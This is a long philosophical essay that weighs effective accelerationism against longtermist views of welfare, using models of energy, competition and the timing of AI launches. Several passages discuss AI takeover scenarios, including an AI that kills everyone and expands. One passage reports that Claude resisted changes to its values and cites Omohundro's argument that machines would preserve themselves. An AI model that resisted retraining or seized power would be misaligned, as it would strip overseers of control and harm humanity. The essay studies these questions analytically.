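Verdon's remark about shrimp could mean that they feel no pain, or that their pain doesn't matter. Whether they feel pain is a question for biologists, and British law has recognised decapod crustaceans, the group that includes shrimp, as sentient since 2022. Farmers kill hundreds of billions of shrimp a year, so even faint pain could add up to a great deal. Verdon objects that reducing this pain "seems not that productive", but the same reasoning would also justify ignoring the pain of a dying pensioner.

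### Whether anyone can game energy

Verdon prefers energy to gross domestic product because the value of a currency changes, whereas the joule is a fixed unit. This is an advantage for comparing ancient Rome with modern Italy, but statisticians still have to decide what to count. A coal-fired power station turns less than half of its heat into electricity. If solar panels replace it and people use as much electricity as before, statisticians who count the coal's heat and the panels' electricity will record a large fall in energy use. Others count the coal that the panels save, and will record no change.

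Energy use can also rise while lives get worse. Americans used about 30 per cent more energy in 1945 than in 1940, and much of the increase went into making and fuelling weapons. Most Americans thought the war was worth fighting because of what an Axis victory would have meant for people.

People have already gamed a measure of energy, although Verdon says there are "not many ways to game" it. In 2012 the government of Northern Ireland began paying businesses for each unit of heat they produced from renewable fuels such as wood pellets. For many boilers the payment was higher than the price of the fuel, and payments were initially uncapped. A business could make money by heating an empty shed, and whistleblowers alleged that some did. The government closed the scheme to new applicants in 2016.

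This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to manage the economy through the money supply, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when officials rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Energy looks hard to game because it costs money, so people normally buy it only for something they want. Once someone rewards them for using it, they have a reason to buy energy they don't otherwise need.

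Verdon could reply that he treats energy use only as a good indicator of how civilisation is doing. That position is easier to defend, but it means that energy matters as a sign of something else he values. Critics suspect that e/acc's supporters have lost sight of this difference. On this view, people notice that healthy, educated societies use a lot of energy, and adopt energy use as a proxy for what they like about those societies. Over time they come to treat it as the goal, and they favour it over human happiness when the two conflict.

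Evolution had no goal, as Pollack's answer to Land implies. So a committed accelerationist would be wrong to say that growth was the goal all along and that humans mistook love and friendship for it.

### Where more energy stops helping

Energy use is a better indicator of well-being where people use little energy than where they use a lot. *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (Jackson et al., 2022) compares countries' energy use with nine measures of well-being. According to the news service EnterpriseAM, eight of the nine improve steeply as energy use increases, then level off somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person per year. These eight include life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply and access to basic sanitation. The world average is about 79 gigajoules per person per year, equivalent to running an electric kettle day and night.

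So the world already produces enough energy for everyone to reach the level where these gains flatten, but distributes it very unevenly. Dozens of countries are below 79 gigajoules per person, and for them Verdon's measure is a fairly good guide. Americans use about 290. Schlesinger, a biogeochemist, thinks much of this consumption is probably frivolous and brings no benefit to health or happiness. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many high-energy countries could in principle use less with little or no loss.

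Other estimates of the levelling-off point range from 60 gigajoules to more than 200. A different approach is to work out the minimum energy that a decent life requires. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) cites a 1985 estimate of 33 gigajoules. But such minimums can be austere. One widely used set of standards, by Rao and Min, allows nine years of schooling, one phone and one television per household, and washing machines shared between households.

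Accelerationists have good reasons not to give up energy growth because of these curves:

- Some of the measures have to level off. No country can give more than 100 per cent of its people access to sanitation, and nobody can score above the top of a happiness scale. A flat curve may partly reflect the limits of the scale.
- The benefits of energy can cross borders. If an American laboratory develops a vaccine, it improves life expectancy in countries that used none of the laboratory's electricity.
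- The curves describe existing technology. People might find new uses for cheap energy, such as removing salt from seawater on a vast scale, that would make life better even in rich countries.

*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) traces the rise of energy use per person through human history and suggests that a continued rise may be "a cultural imperative" if our species is to survive. That is possible, but the past rise does not show that our survival depends on a further one.

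The curves also concern energy *per person*. The 290 gigajoules that one American uses could supply nearly four people at the world average. On the total view, energy that supported additional people with good lives would keep adding value long after each person had enough. Welfare could then grow without limit as energy use grew, provided the energy went to beings with good lives. Jackson and colleagues studied countries where humans used the energy, so they did not have to ask whether the users could feel anything.

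### Whether the winners will feel anything

Verdon and bayeslord expect growth to bring consciousness. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they suggest that consciousness is a "natural limit of intelligence" and that enough scale and optimisation would produce it through a phase transition, much as water suddenly becomes ice when it is cold enough. If they are right about this, and right that conscious intelligences would outcompete "zombies", accelerationists and longtermists have much less to disagree about, because the most successful civilisation would at least be conscious.

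The forecast about zombies matters only if the claim about phase transitions is wrong, because if every sufficiently intelligent system were conscious, there would be no highly intelligent zombies. The forecast also depends on what "zombie" means. Philosophers usually mean a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but feels nothing. Competition can't weed out such a being, because it would do everything its conscious rival did. Verdon and bayeslord presumably have in mind machines that lack some ability which only consciousness provides, but they don't say which ability.

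They could appeal to evolution, but it may not show that intelligent machines would be conscious. Many intelligent animals seem to be conscious, so consciousness is probably useful, but it may be useful only to brains, as flapping is useful to birds and not to airliners. Or it may be a by-product, like the redness of blood, which has no use itself but comes with a molecule that carries oxygen. Computers already play chess and write software, which once only conscious beings could do, and we don't know that they feel anything.

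Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues tried to make the question easier to answer in 2023. They couldn't rely on what AI systems say about themselves, because developers train these systems on human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings. So they used several scientific theories of consciousness to draw up 14 indicators to look for in a system's design. According to one theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so one indicator is a mechanism for doing this. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators.

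Butlin and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Other researchers deny this. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure rather than its software, think an ordinary digital computer would feel almost nothing even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. If either view is right, machines could become arbitrarily intelligent without the phase transition. This would be disastrous for the manifesto's plan of moving "the light of consciousness/intelligence" into non-biological materials, because consciousness would be lost in the move.

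### Bostrom's joyless competitors

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes how competition might remove consciousness, or joy. He imagines people who have copied their minds into computers. To keep up with rivals, they replace parts of their minds with standard modules that work better, perhaps one for arithmetic and another for negotiation. If the modules aren't conscious and the process continues, society may eventually contain no one whose welfare matters, even if it is richer and cleverer than ours.

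In another of his scenarios, the competitors stay conscious but give up everything except work. Humour, music, play and love may have helped our ancestors attract mates and allies. If future workers can prove their abilities more easily, such as by letting customers inspect their code, then those who spend time on music will lose business to those who don't. The winners might spend their lives on repetitive drudgery that makes some product very slightly better.

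Bostrom presents these as possibilities rather than forecasts, and drudgery might not be efficient. If workers who enjoy themselves have better ideas, employers would want them to have some enjoyment, but only as much as improved the product. Bostrom thought that preventing such outcomes might take a singleton, possibly a democratic world government, which could tax the joyless or protect those who live well. Verdon wants companies, cultures and governments to keep one another in check, so even a democratic singleton would look to him like the central control he opposes.

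### The fastest colonists

Hanson (1998) applies a similar argument to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He imagines colonists who land at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Their values vary, each colony decides for itself, and an unclaimed star belongs to whoever arrives first. If this continues long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose habits let them move fastest, whatever the first settlers wanted.

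His central equation is simple. If a colony launches *N* seeds, and *A* seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey, the colony has on average

*G* = *N*/*A*

successors. Frontier colonists travel at the highest average speed at which *G* is still at least 1. Suppose a colony has 1,100 units of resources, spends 100 on a launching station, and can then build 1,000 seeds at one unit each. If one seed in a thousand survives, *G* is exactly 1. A neighbouring colony that spends 500 units on concert halls can launch only 500 seeds, so *G* is 0.5 and its line soon dies out. It could stay longer and save up, but by then other colonists would have taken the stars ahead.

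The same reasoning makes tough seeds extremely valuable. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, a seed twice as good at penetrating the dust between the stars has a one-in-a-million chance, and one twice as good again has a one-in-a-thousand chance. This is because halving the danger at every point takes the square root of the chance of survival. Frontier colonists would therefore devote a lot of resources to armour.

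Hanson's model covers what colonists do and leaves open how they feel. They might love their work, but in the model this would help them only where it made them faster. They also might not do well by Verdon's measure. Hanson expects very few colonists to stay far behind the frontier, and those few would hurry to catch up, leaving large amounts of resources unused. A wave of the fastest possible colonists could pass through a galaxy without collecting most of its starlight. Haste can also be a mistake for colonists who want to win. In two cases Hanson analyses, the successful strategy is to stay at home until local growth slows, because a colony that is still growing quickly will soon be able to launch many more seeds.

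Colonists who care about welfare might keep up by racing first and building good lives later. Each seed would need only some extra instructions for what to do after the race. If these slowed it by one part in a trillion, after ten billion light years it would be a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends before such a small handicap matters. Computers can also check copies of their instructions against one another, which would prevent most of the mutations that selection acts on.

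*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives another reason for doubt. Hanson's seeds make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. If probes can cross most of the distance in a single journey, it has only a few. Hanson himself writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. So competition need not eliminate welfare, but the colonists would have to decide to preserve it before they set out.

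### Pleasure and pain per joule

Even a conscious civilisation could be terrible. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers matter that someone has designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each joule, which he calls hedonium, and its opposite, dolorium, which produces as much pain as possible. Either would be so much more intense than ordinary life that a hedonist could estimate the value of a colonised galaxy from these two alone:

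value = *H* × (energy spent on hedonium) − *D* × (energy spent on dolorium)

*H* is the pleasure per joule of hedonium and *D* is the pain per joule of dolorium. By default, Shulman assumes they are equal. Pain may seem stronger to us because a fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while one act of mating adds only a few. But a designer trying to maximise pleasure or pain doesn't have to reproduce this evolutionary imbalance. If *H* and *D* are equal, the galaxy is good as long as it contains more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thinks even weak benevolence could ensure that.

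Arguing from entropy, the blogger Gwern replied that far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, so if pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure will take more free energy to create and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution attached pain to damage because the warning was useful, and that the designer of an artificial mind could attach pain to something else or leave it out. That seems right for a mind that doesn't have to respond to the outside world. A body's entropy indicates how well it is working, but how that state feels depends on how the brain interprets it.

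Other reasons cast more doubt on the assumption of symmetry. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions views on which we mainly want to be rid of needs and discomforts. If so, perfect contentment may be as good as experience gets, while pain has no similar limit. Shulman also accepts that measuring pleasure against pain involves moral judgments. Suppose a galaxy spends 80 per cent of its energy on hedonium and 20 per cent on dolorium. If *H* and *D* are both 1, its value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. But someone who thinks a unit of suffering matters ten times as much as a unit of pleasure would put it at 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which is worse than an empty galaxy.

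Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, does not dispute that it is possible to create beings with greater pleasures and pains than ours. For a hedonist, then, the energy a civilisation controls determines how much is at stake but not whether the result is good or bad, because the same starlight could power either hedonium or dolorium.

### Survival, abundance and the best futures

A civilisation might survive, grow rich and make nearly everyone happy, and still miss most of what it could have achieved. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill compares the value of surviving with the value of making the future better if we do survive. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and, if we do, the future will be only 10 per cent as good as the best we could realistically achieve. He says these figures are close to his own views. The expected value of the future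 is then 8 per cent of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 per cent. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

To explain how a future could fall far below its potential, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe what they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, and nature has recovered. Many accelerationists would be delighted with this, but on the total view a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times better. The people in the utopia might also mistreat digital minds, or allow whoever reached other stars first to keep those stars forever.

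A civilisation that aimed at welfare might still choose the wrong theory of it. Hedonists and objective list theorists mostly agree about how to help people today, but a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind would have to choose between them. An objective list theorist would think it had wasted nearly everything if it filled the galaxy with blissful "happiness machines" that had no autonomy or friendships, and a hedonist might think the same if it chose rich human lives full of striving and art instead.

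MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors and every value equally likely, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others scores about 0.034, compared with 0.48 for one of the very best. A low score on one factor can ruin a future that is otherwise excellent, much as chronic pain can ruin a life that is going well in every other way.

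An accelerationist could object that the factors aren't independent, since wealth, health, knowledge and freedom have often risen together. If all five factors always had the same value, the product would average one sixth, more than five times the average for independent factors. That would still be well below 1, and wealth alone may not resolve the questions about digital minds and theories of welfare.

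The economic argument that growth and welfare converge is that people pursuing their own interests have made the whole world richer, although few were trying to. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this extends to everything of value. Trade rewards people for improving their own lives and their customers' lives, but not for creating additional happy beings who can't pay for their own existence. It may even reward people for creating digital servants whose welfare is poor. They also consider a possibility more favourable to e/acc. Almost anyone with ambitious goals will acquire knowledge, build complex systems and carry out feats of engineering. If these things are good in themselves, growth would produce value without anyone aiming at it. But only someone who values knowledge or complexity apart from anyone's experience could find much value in a galaxy of unconscious machines.

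Another objection concerns their definition of value. If common-sense utopia is less than half as good as the best future, then by their definition an even chance of the best future or extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would surely prefer the utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, and add that taking such a gamble with other people's lives could be wrong even if it is the better option. But they reply that it is surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral view on which common-sense utopia comes closer to the best future. Someone who trusts the intuition more than these attempts to construct moral views can reasonably disagree.

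The multiplication model also can't produce a number below zero, though a future full of suffering would be worse than no future at all. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves about four to ten times as much weight as happiness, so the galaxy that spent a fifth of its energy on dolorium would be worth nothing at best. But according to a contribution to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a tiny score need not be bleak. The joy in common-sense utopia would be real, and could far exceed all the joy there has ever been.

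MacAskill thinks the most serious objection is that we may not know how to make the far future better. Verdon's goal has a practical advantage here, because we do know how to build power stations. MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, many thriving moral outlooks and many options open. Verdon also wants to keep cultures varied and adaptable, but he relies on competition to select among them, whereas MacAskill wants people to make the major decisions after careful reflection. In Hanson's model, competition selects the fastest colonists, whether or not anyone would choose to live as they do.

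## How each account ranks AI outcomes

A powerful AI could determine what fills the galaxy long before any race between colonists does. The table rates five outcomes by how much energy civilisation captures, total welfare, and welfare on a person-affecting view. The energy column applies Verdon's measure literally and leaves out his and bayeslord's hope that consciousness will survive.

| Outcome | Energy captured | Total view | Person-affecting view |
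|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps humans to flourish and expand | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent for people who live to see it |
| An AI without experiences kills everyone and expands | Excellent | Almost worthless | Terrible |
| An AI with good experiences kills everyone and expands | Excellent | Possibly close to the best | Terrible |
| Humans delay advanced AI by ten years | Tiny loss | Tiny loss | Serious loss, because many people die waiting |
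| Technology stagnates permanently | Almost worthless | Tiny fraction of the possible value | Roughly as good as life today |

All three standards favour an AI that helps humans to flourish and expand, but the energy measure would favour leaving humans behind if looking after them slowed the expansion.

Despite their disagreements, accelerationists and longtermists both consider permanent stagnation a bad outcome. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* calls keeping civilisation in a static equilibrium "a recipe for catastrophic failure". For Bostrom, permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. On the total view the loss is enormous, because ten billion people on Earth are only a ten-trillionth of the biological population he thought the supercluster could hold. The loss is much smaller for someone who accepts Parfit's cap on how much value population size can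 add.

If an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with good lives of its own, people who value welfare might judge the outcome differently from people who value humanity. Bostrom's larger estimate of 10³⁸ lives was already for simulated minds, so on the total view the new population could far outweigh the eight billion dead. Many longtermists would still call the killing a monstrous wrong, and would want much better evidence that the AI feels anything. Verdon and bayeslord express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compare fear of successors to an ancestral species fearing its own descendants. So accelerationists and defenders of the total view could both see some good in this outcome, while someone with a person-affecting view would count the deaths against it without counting the new lives in its favor.

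### A goal with no term for who survives

Someone who wanted civilisation to capture as much energy as possible could write the goal as

*G* = ∫ *P*(*t*) d*t*

where *P*(*t*) is the power that intelligent systems capture at time *t*. Human deaths affect *G* only through their effect on *P*. If an unconscious AI killed everyone and surrounded the Sun with collectors, *P* would fall by about 20 trillion watts and then rise to 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The collectors would make up for a lost century of human energy use in less than a thousandth of a second. Replacing captured energy with entropy produced would change the numbers but still leave out who survives.

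Under a literal thermodynamic goal, human extinction is a loss if nothing follows it, but not if machines go on to expand. The goal therefore gives its followers reason to fear asteroids, nuclear war, and an AI that destroys civilisation and then breaks down, but not a competent AI successor.

Verdon came close to this position on Manifold in 2026, when Steve Hsu asked what he would tell people who don't care how much better the successors are if humans disappear. Verdon said he understood the wish, because evolution favours creatures that want their genes to last, but he thought we should consider every competing tribe and idea impartially. He called for a "substrate-agnostic" morality and said he was trying to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", meaning roughly how long it persists. He expects some humans to change their genes, others to merge with machines, and purely synthetic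 beings to exist alongside them, and he told Hsu he was "at peace with all these paths happening".

He did not say that he would welcome extinction, and he added that we should avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there". But in the same interview he objected that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics. If he still wants to avoid suffering, he needs to add a term for welfare to his measure.

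### What a ten-year delay costs

On Bostrom's assumptions from 2003, ten years out of a billion is one part in 10⁸. To apply this to AI, we need an estimate of the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability of an AI catastrophe into four steps:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over important decisions, *p*₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and *p*₄ that they come to conflict later and nobody can correct them. If each probability is 50 per cent, the combined probability is about 19 per cent. This figure is meant to illustrate radical agnosticism, and published estimates run from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent.

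Suppose that launching advanced AI today carries a 20 per cent risk of a bad outcome, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After ten years the risk would be about 7 per cent. The delay would raise the chance of a good outcome by 13 percentage points and give up a hundred-millionth of the future. It would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only a millionth as much.

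The same arithmetic applies to energy. A civilisation that captured starlight for a billion years would lose only a hundred-millionth of its total by starting ten years late, so a patient accelerationist could accept long delays. The two camps differ more over which disasters a delay would have to prevent to be worthwhile.

However, waiting has other dangers. As Growiec and Prettner note, AI accounts for about ten percentage points of Ord's one-in-six risk by 2100. That leaves roughly one in fifteen for everything else, such as engineered pandemics. If a successful AI would end those dangers, a ten-year delay would prolong our exposure to them, with about a 0.7 per cent chance of disaster over the decade. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to cut the AI risk by about 0.6 percentage points, nearly a million times more than before.

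Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) likewise weighs the danger of launching AI against the dangers of waiting. If *h* is the yearly risk from waiting and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the AI risk (0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year), the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). After that, waiting another year would add more risk than it removed. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

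The next table applies these rules to an AI risk that starts at 20 per cent. It counts only the years after a successful launch.

| Other dangers | Cut in AI risk that justifies a ten-year delay | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the future lasts a billion years | 0.0000008 percentage points | 160 years |
| One in fifteen per century until AI ends them | 0.6 percentage points | 33 years |
| One in five per century, forever | 1.8 percentage points | 22 years |

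The last row uses the 20 per cent risk per century from Thorstad's argument. A civilisation facing that much risk can't expect to last long, so each year of delay takes up a larger share of its expected future. A ten-year delay is still worthwhile if safety research lowers AI risk by close to 13 percentage points.

How much a delay matters depends on whether the recurring danger exists before AI arrives. If AI brings a new risk every year after its launch, launching sooner does not help anyone escape that risk, because civilisation would survive for the same average time after the launch whenever it took place. A delay then loses almost nothing, and anyone who values the years of waiting gains them.

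A delay could also make AI more dangerous, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways it might do so. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. If a delay that works lowers the risk by 13 percentage points and one that backfires raises it by 26, delaying makes sense only if it is more than twice as likely to work as to backfire. Bostrom also worries that a pause might become a permanent ban. With the numbers used here, and ignoring other dangers, a 14 per cent chance of a permanent ban would cancel the benefit of waiting.

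With these numbers, someone who literally wants to maximise energy and someone who holds the total view could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait. If the AI would go on to expand, without feeling anything, in 19 out of 20 takeovers, then a 20 per cent chance of takeover is only a 1 per cent chance of failure for the energy maximiser. By that standard, a ten-year delay that halved the risk would save half a percentage point, less than the 0.7 points it lost to pandemics and other dangers. On the total view, the same delay would save ten points, so it would be well worth having.

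### If only people now alive count

Bostrom's 2026 paper looks at the timing of AI from a person-affecting perspective. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep their risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once, as opposed to never, therefore increases their life expectancy if

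(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true as long as *x* is below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Anyone who expects value from waiting needs a richer model. Bostrom gives the expected remaining years of life, if the launch takes place at time *t*, as

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁

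Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *p*(*t*) is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The left-hand part is the number of years people live while they wait. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years lived afterward.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting about eight months before launch if the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A year's research removes about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, and four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also reduces expected survival by two points. In this model a ten-year delay would be a mistake even if it removed all the risk, because 22 per cent of people would die first, more than the 20 per cent expected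 to die in an immediate launch.

That result depends on a death rate that is too high for the near future. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. His formula has 2.5 per cent dying each year. A constant rate of one in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. If rejuvenation would rescue everyone still alive at the launch, the relevant figure is the number who die before it. With the actual death rate, the best wait under his formula is about 11 years instead of eight months, with the launch coming when the risk has fallen to 6 per cent instead of 19. The wait would be slightly shorter if the formula allowed for people ageing in the meantime. A ten-year delay would be better than an immediate launch if it cut the risk by between five and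 six percentage points.

Bostrom also calculates that if people discount later years of life by 3 per cent a year, the best wait in the same example rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, he recommends launching immediately. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch too, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from speed and less to lose.

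He thinks the most valuable time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the real system and might make it much safer within weeks or months, before they ran out of easy safety improvements. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

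The 97 per cent figure is hard to accept as a rule for governments. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also be read as the expected fraction of people who die. His simple model would therefore approve of killing 96 per cent of humanity for certain so that the other 4 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would think this a terrible crime. One can reject that conclusion without adopting the total view, for example by requiring people's consent or by giving less weight to the thousandth year of a life than to the fortieth.

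In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom favors speed because he wants to save people from disease and old age, not because of e/acc's thermodynamics. By his measure, an AI that killed those people and captured a galaxy's energy would be a complete failure. He had already argued in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian should balance safety against speed, and the paper doesn't reverse that argument. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and warns that his models don't imply any particular policy.

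### How much risk wealth is worth

Growiec and Prettner also judge the future by human welfare, but they accept far less risk than Bostrom. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between ordinary economic growth of 1.75 per cent a year and an AI that would raise growth to 30 per cent but might kill everyone at once. In their preferred version, the planner accepts the AI only if that risk is below 0.28 per cent.

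The planner is cautious because of how they assume welfare depends on consumption:

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*θ*) − 1)/(1 − *θ*)

*C* is consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival, and *θ* determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *θ* is 1.5, welfare can never exceed 2, however rich people become. A planner already close to that limit has little to gain from faster growth, while death would reduce welfare to zero. If *θ* is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 per cent.

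The 0.28 per cent threshold also depends on how far current consumption is above the minimum. The paper's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which gives them 99.5 per cent of the maximum possible welfare. Fifty times the minimum is more realistic for a rich country. At that level, with the same *θ*, the planner would accept a risk of about 9 per cent. This is still much lower than 97 per cent, but it weakens the case for caution.

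The remaining gap comes mostly from which benefits of AI each model includes. Growiec and Prettner's planner gets richer but doesn't live longer, while Bostrom's patients gain centuries of life. The planner also discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, which longtermists reject, and places no value on additional people. In one case Growiec and Prettner consider, the danger keeps growing along with consumption after AI takes over. In their preferred version, the planner then never builds AI.

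They also ask how much the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI. Even with *θ* = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a single 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because AI would be making everyone vastly richer, but the result suggests that present spending on safety is far too low. Someone who cared only about energy would have no reason to pay to prevent a takeover by an AI that was certain to expand.

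### Why accelerationists expect no catastrophe

Verdon can say that these rankings don't matter much because he doesn't expect AI to kill us. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, his reason was that customers want reliable products. He gave Hsu several more reasons on Manifold.

He argues that capitalism already aligns beings with different interests. In his view, we can live with companies, which are mixtures of people, computers and procedures, because trade turns self-interest into a kind of "emergent altruism". This works only while each side has something the other wants. Growiec and Prettner point out that competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, because those that keep slower humans in charge lose business. Once machines can do every job more cheaply, people have little left to trade except what they already own, and they would need someone to enforce their property rights. American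 farmers were not hostile to horses and mules, but they replaced them with cheaper tractors, and the country's total fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to only a few million by 1960.

Verdon also thinks that people wrongly imagine machines as greedy humans. He described current systems as having little or no interest in their own survival, since they start up, read some notes, do some work and shut down. He conceded that this could change if AI systems persist for longer. However, Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself, and his argument doesn't depend on an evolved fear of death. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted changes to its values. This is some evidence that a system can protect its goals without having evolved to do so, although resisting retraining is much less dangerous than taking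 over.

He hopes for a symbiosis in which humans help machines to persist and machines improve human health and intelligence. He warns that people who threaten to bomb data centres may provoke the war they fear and, more generally, that people obsessed with a disaster may explore ways of causing it. This does happen, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory where scientists were studying how to stop it. But thinking about a danger can also reduce it. Flying has become much safer because engineers have spent decades thinking about plane crashes.

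### Could one AI take almost everything?

Verdon's preferred safeguard is to spread AI widely so that no company or country can dominate the rest. In July 2026 he argued about this with roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. Verdon said physics makes a singleton AI "far from optimal". Roon replied that one better replicator could take almost everything.

Selection theory supports roon's view if the competitors need the same things. Suppose one type of replicator leaves 1 per cent more descendants per generation than another. If it starts as one in a million, it makes up half the population after about 1,400 generations, and after another 1,400 its rival is down to one in a million. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same bacteria, and one species died out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

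But when Gause combined the loser with a third species, which fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived. Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra developed equations that explain why. In a simple case, the number *N*₁ of one species changes at the rate

d*N*₁/d*t* = *rN*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *aN*₂)/*K*)

*N*₂ is the number of the other species, which follows the same equation with the two numbers swapped. *r* is the growth rate of a small population, *K* is the most animals of one species that the habitat can support, and *a* is how strongly a member of the other species competes relative to a member of the same species. If *K* is 100 and *a* is 0.5, the populations settle at about 67 each. If *a* is greater than 1, whichever species gets ahead eliminates the other.

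AI systems that run on the same chips and electricity compete for nearly everything, so *a* might be close to 1. They may also find it harder than animals to keep separate niches, because an AI that obtained a rival's software could use it at once, while a shark can't acquire an eagle's wings. Growiec and Prettner add that perfect copies of a slightly better AI could run on all available hardware and improve themselves further, so one system may eventually dominate even if several start together.

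The distance between space colonies supports Verdon's case. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied three strains of *E. coli* that competed as in rock-paper-scissors. The first poisoned the second, the second outgrew the third, and the third, which was resistant to the poison, outgrew the first. All three survived on a plate, where they competed only with their neighbours, but one strain took over in a well-mixed flask. Computers connected by fast networks resemble the flask, while colonies light years apart are more like the plate. Diversity might therefore return after an AI had spread through space, even if one system had won on Earth.

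Roon could be right about who wins and Verdon about what follows. All known life descends from a common ancestor that lived roughly four billion years ago. Other organisms probably lived alongside it but left no known descendants. The common ancestor's descendants took over almost everything and then diversified into bacteria, oaks and whales. An AI's copies could diversify in the same way and even compete with one another. Nobody would call the result a singleton, but everyone outside the winning lineage would still have lost.

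We also can't predict what will happen from the phrase "far from optimal". Planting fields of identical potatoes left Ireland vulnerable to the blight that arrived in 1845, but farmers did it because the fields produced a lot of food until then. A singleton might be similarly fragile, or it might keep many designs in reserve and test them against one another. If it had already removed every rival, it could also survive for a long time without being especially efficient, because physics doesn't guarantee that a competitor would appear to exploit its mistakes.

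Verdon seems to recognise this danger. He told Hsu that the greatest threat is "a huge gap in capabilities", which would let one company or country control the others, and that Anthropic seems close to creating a singleton. The risk of such control is a good reason to want power spread out, but it doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and nobody would need to campaign against singletons if physics reliably prevented them.

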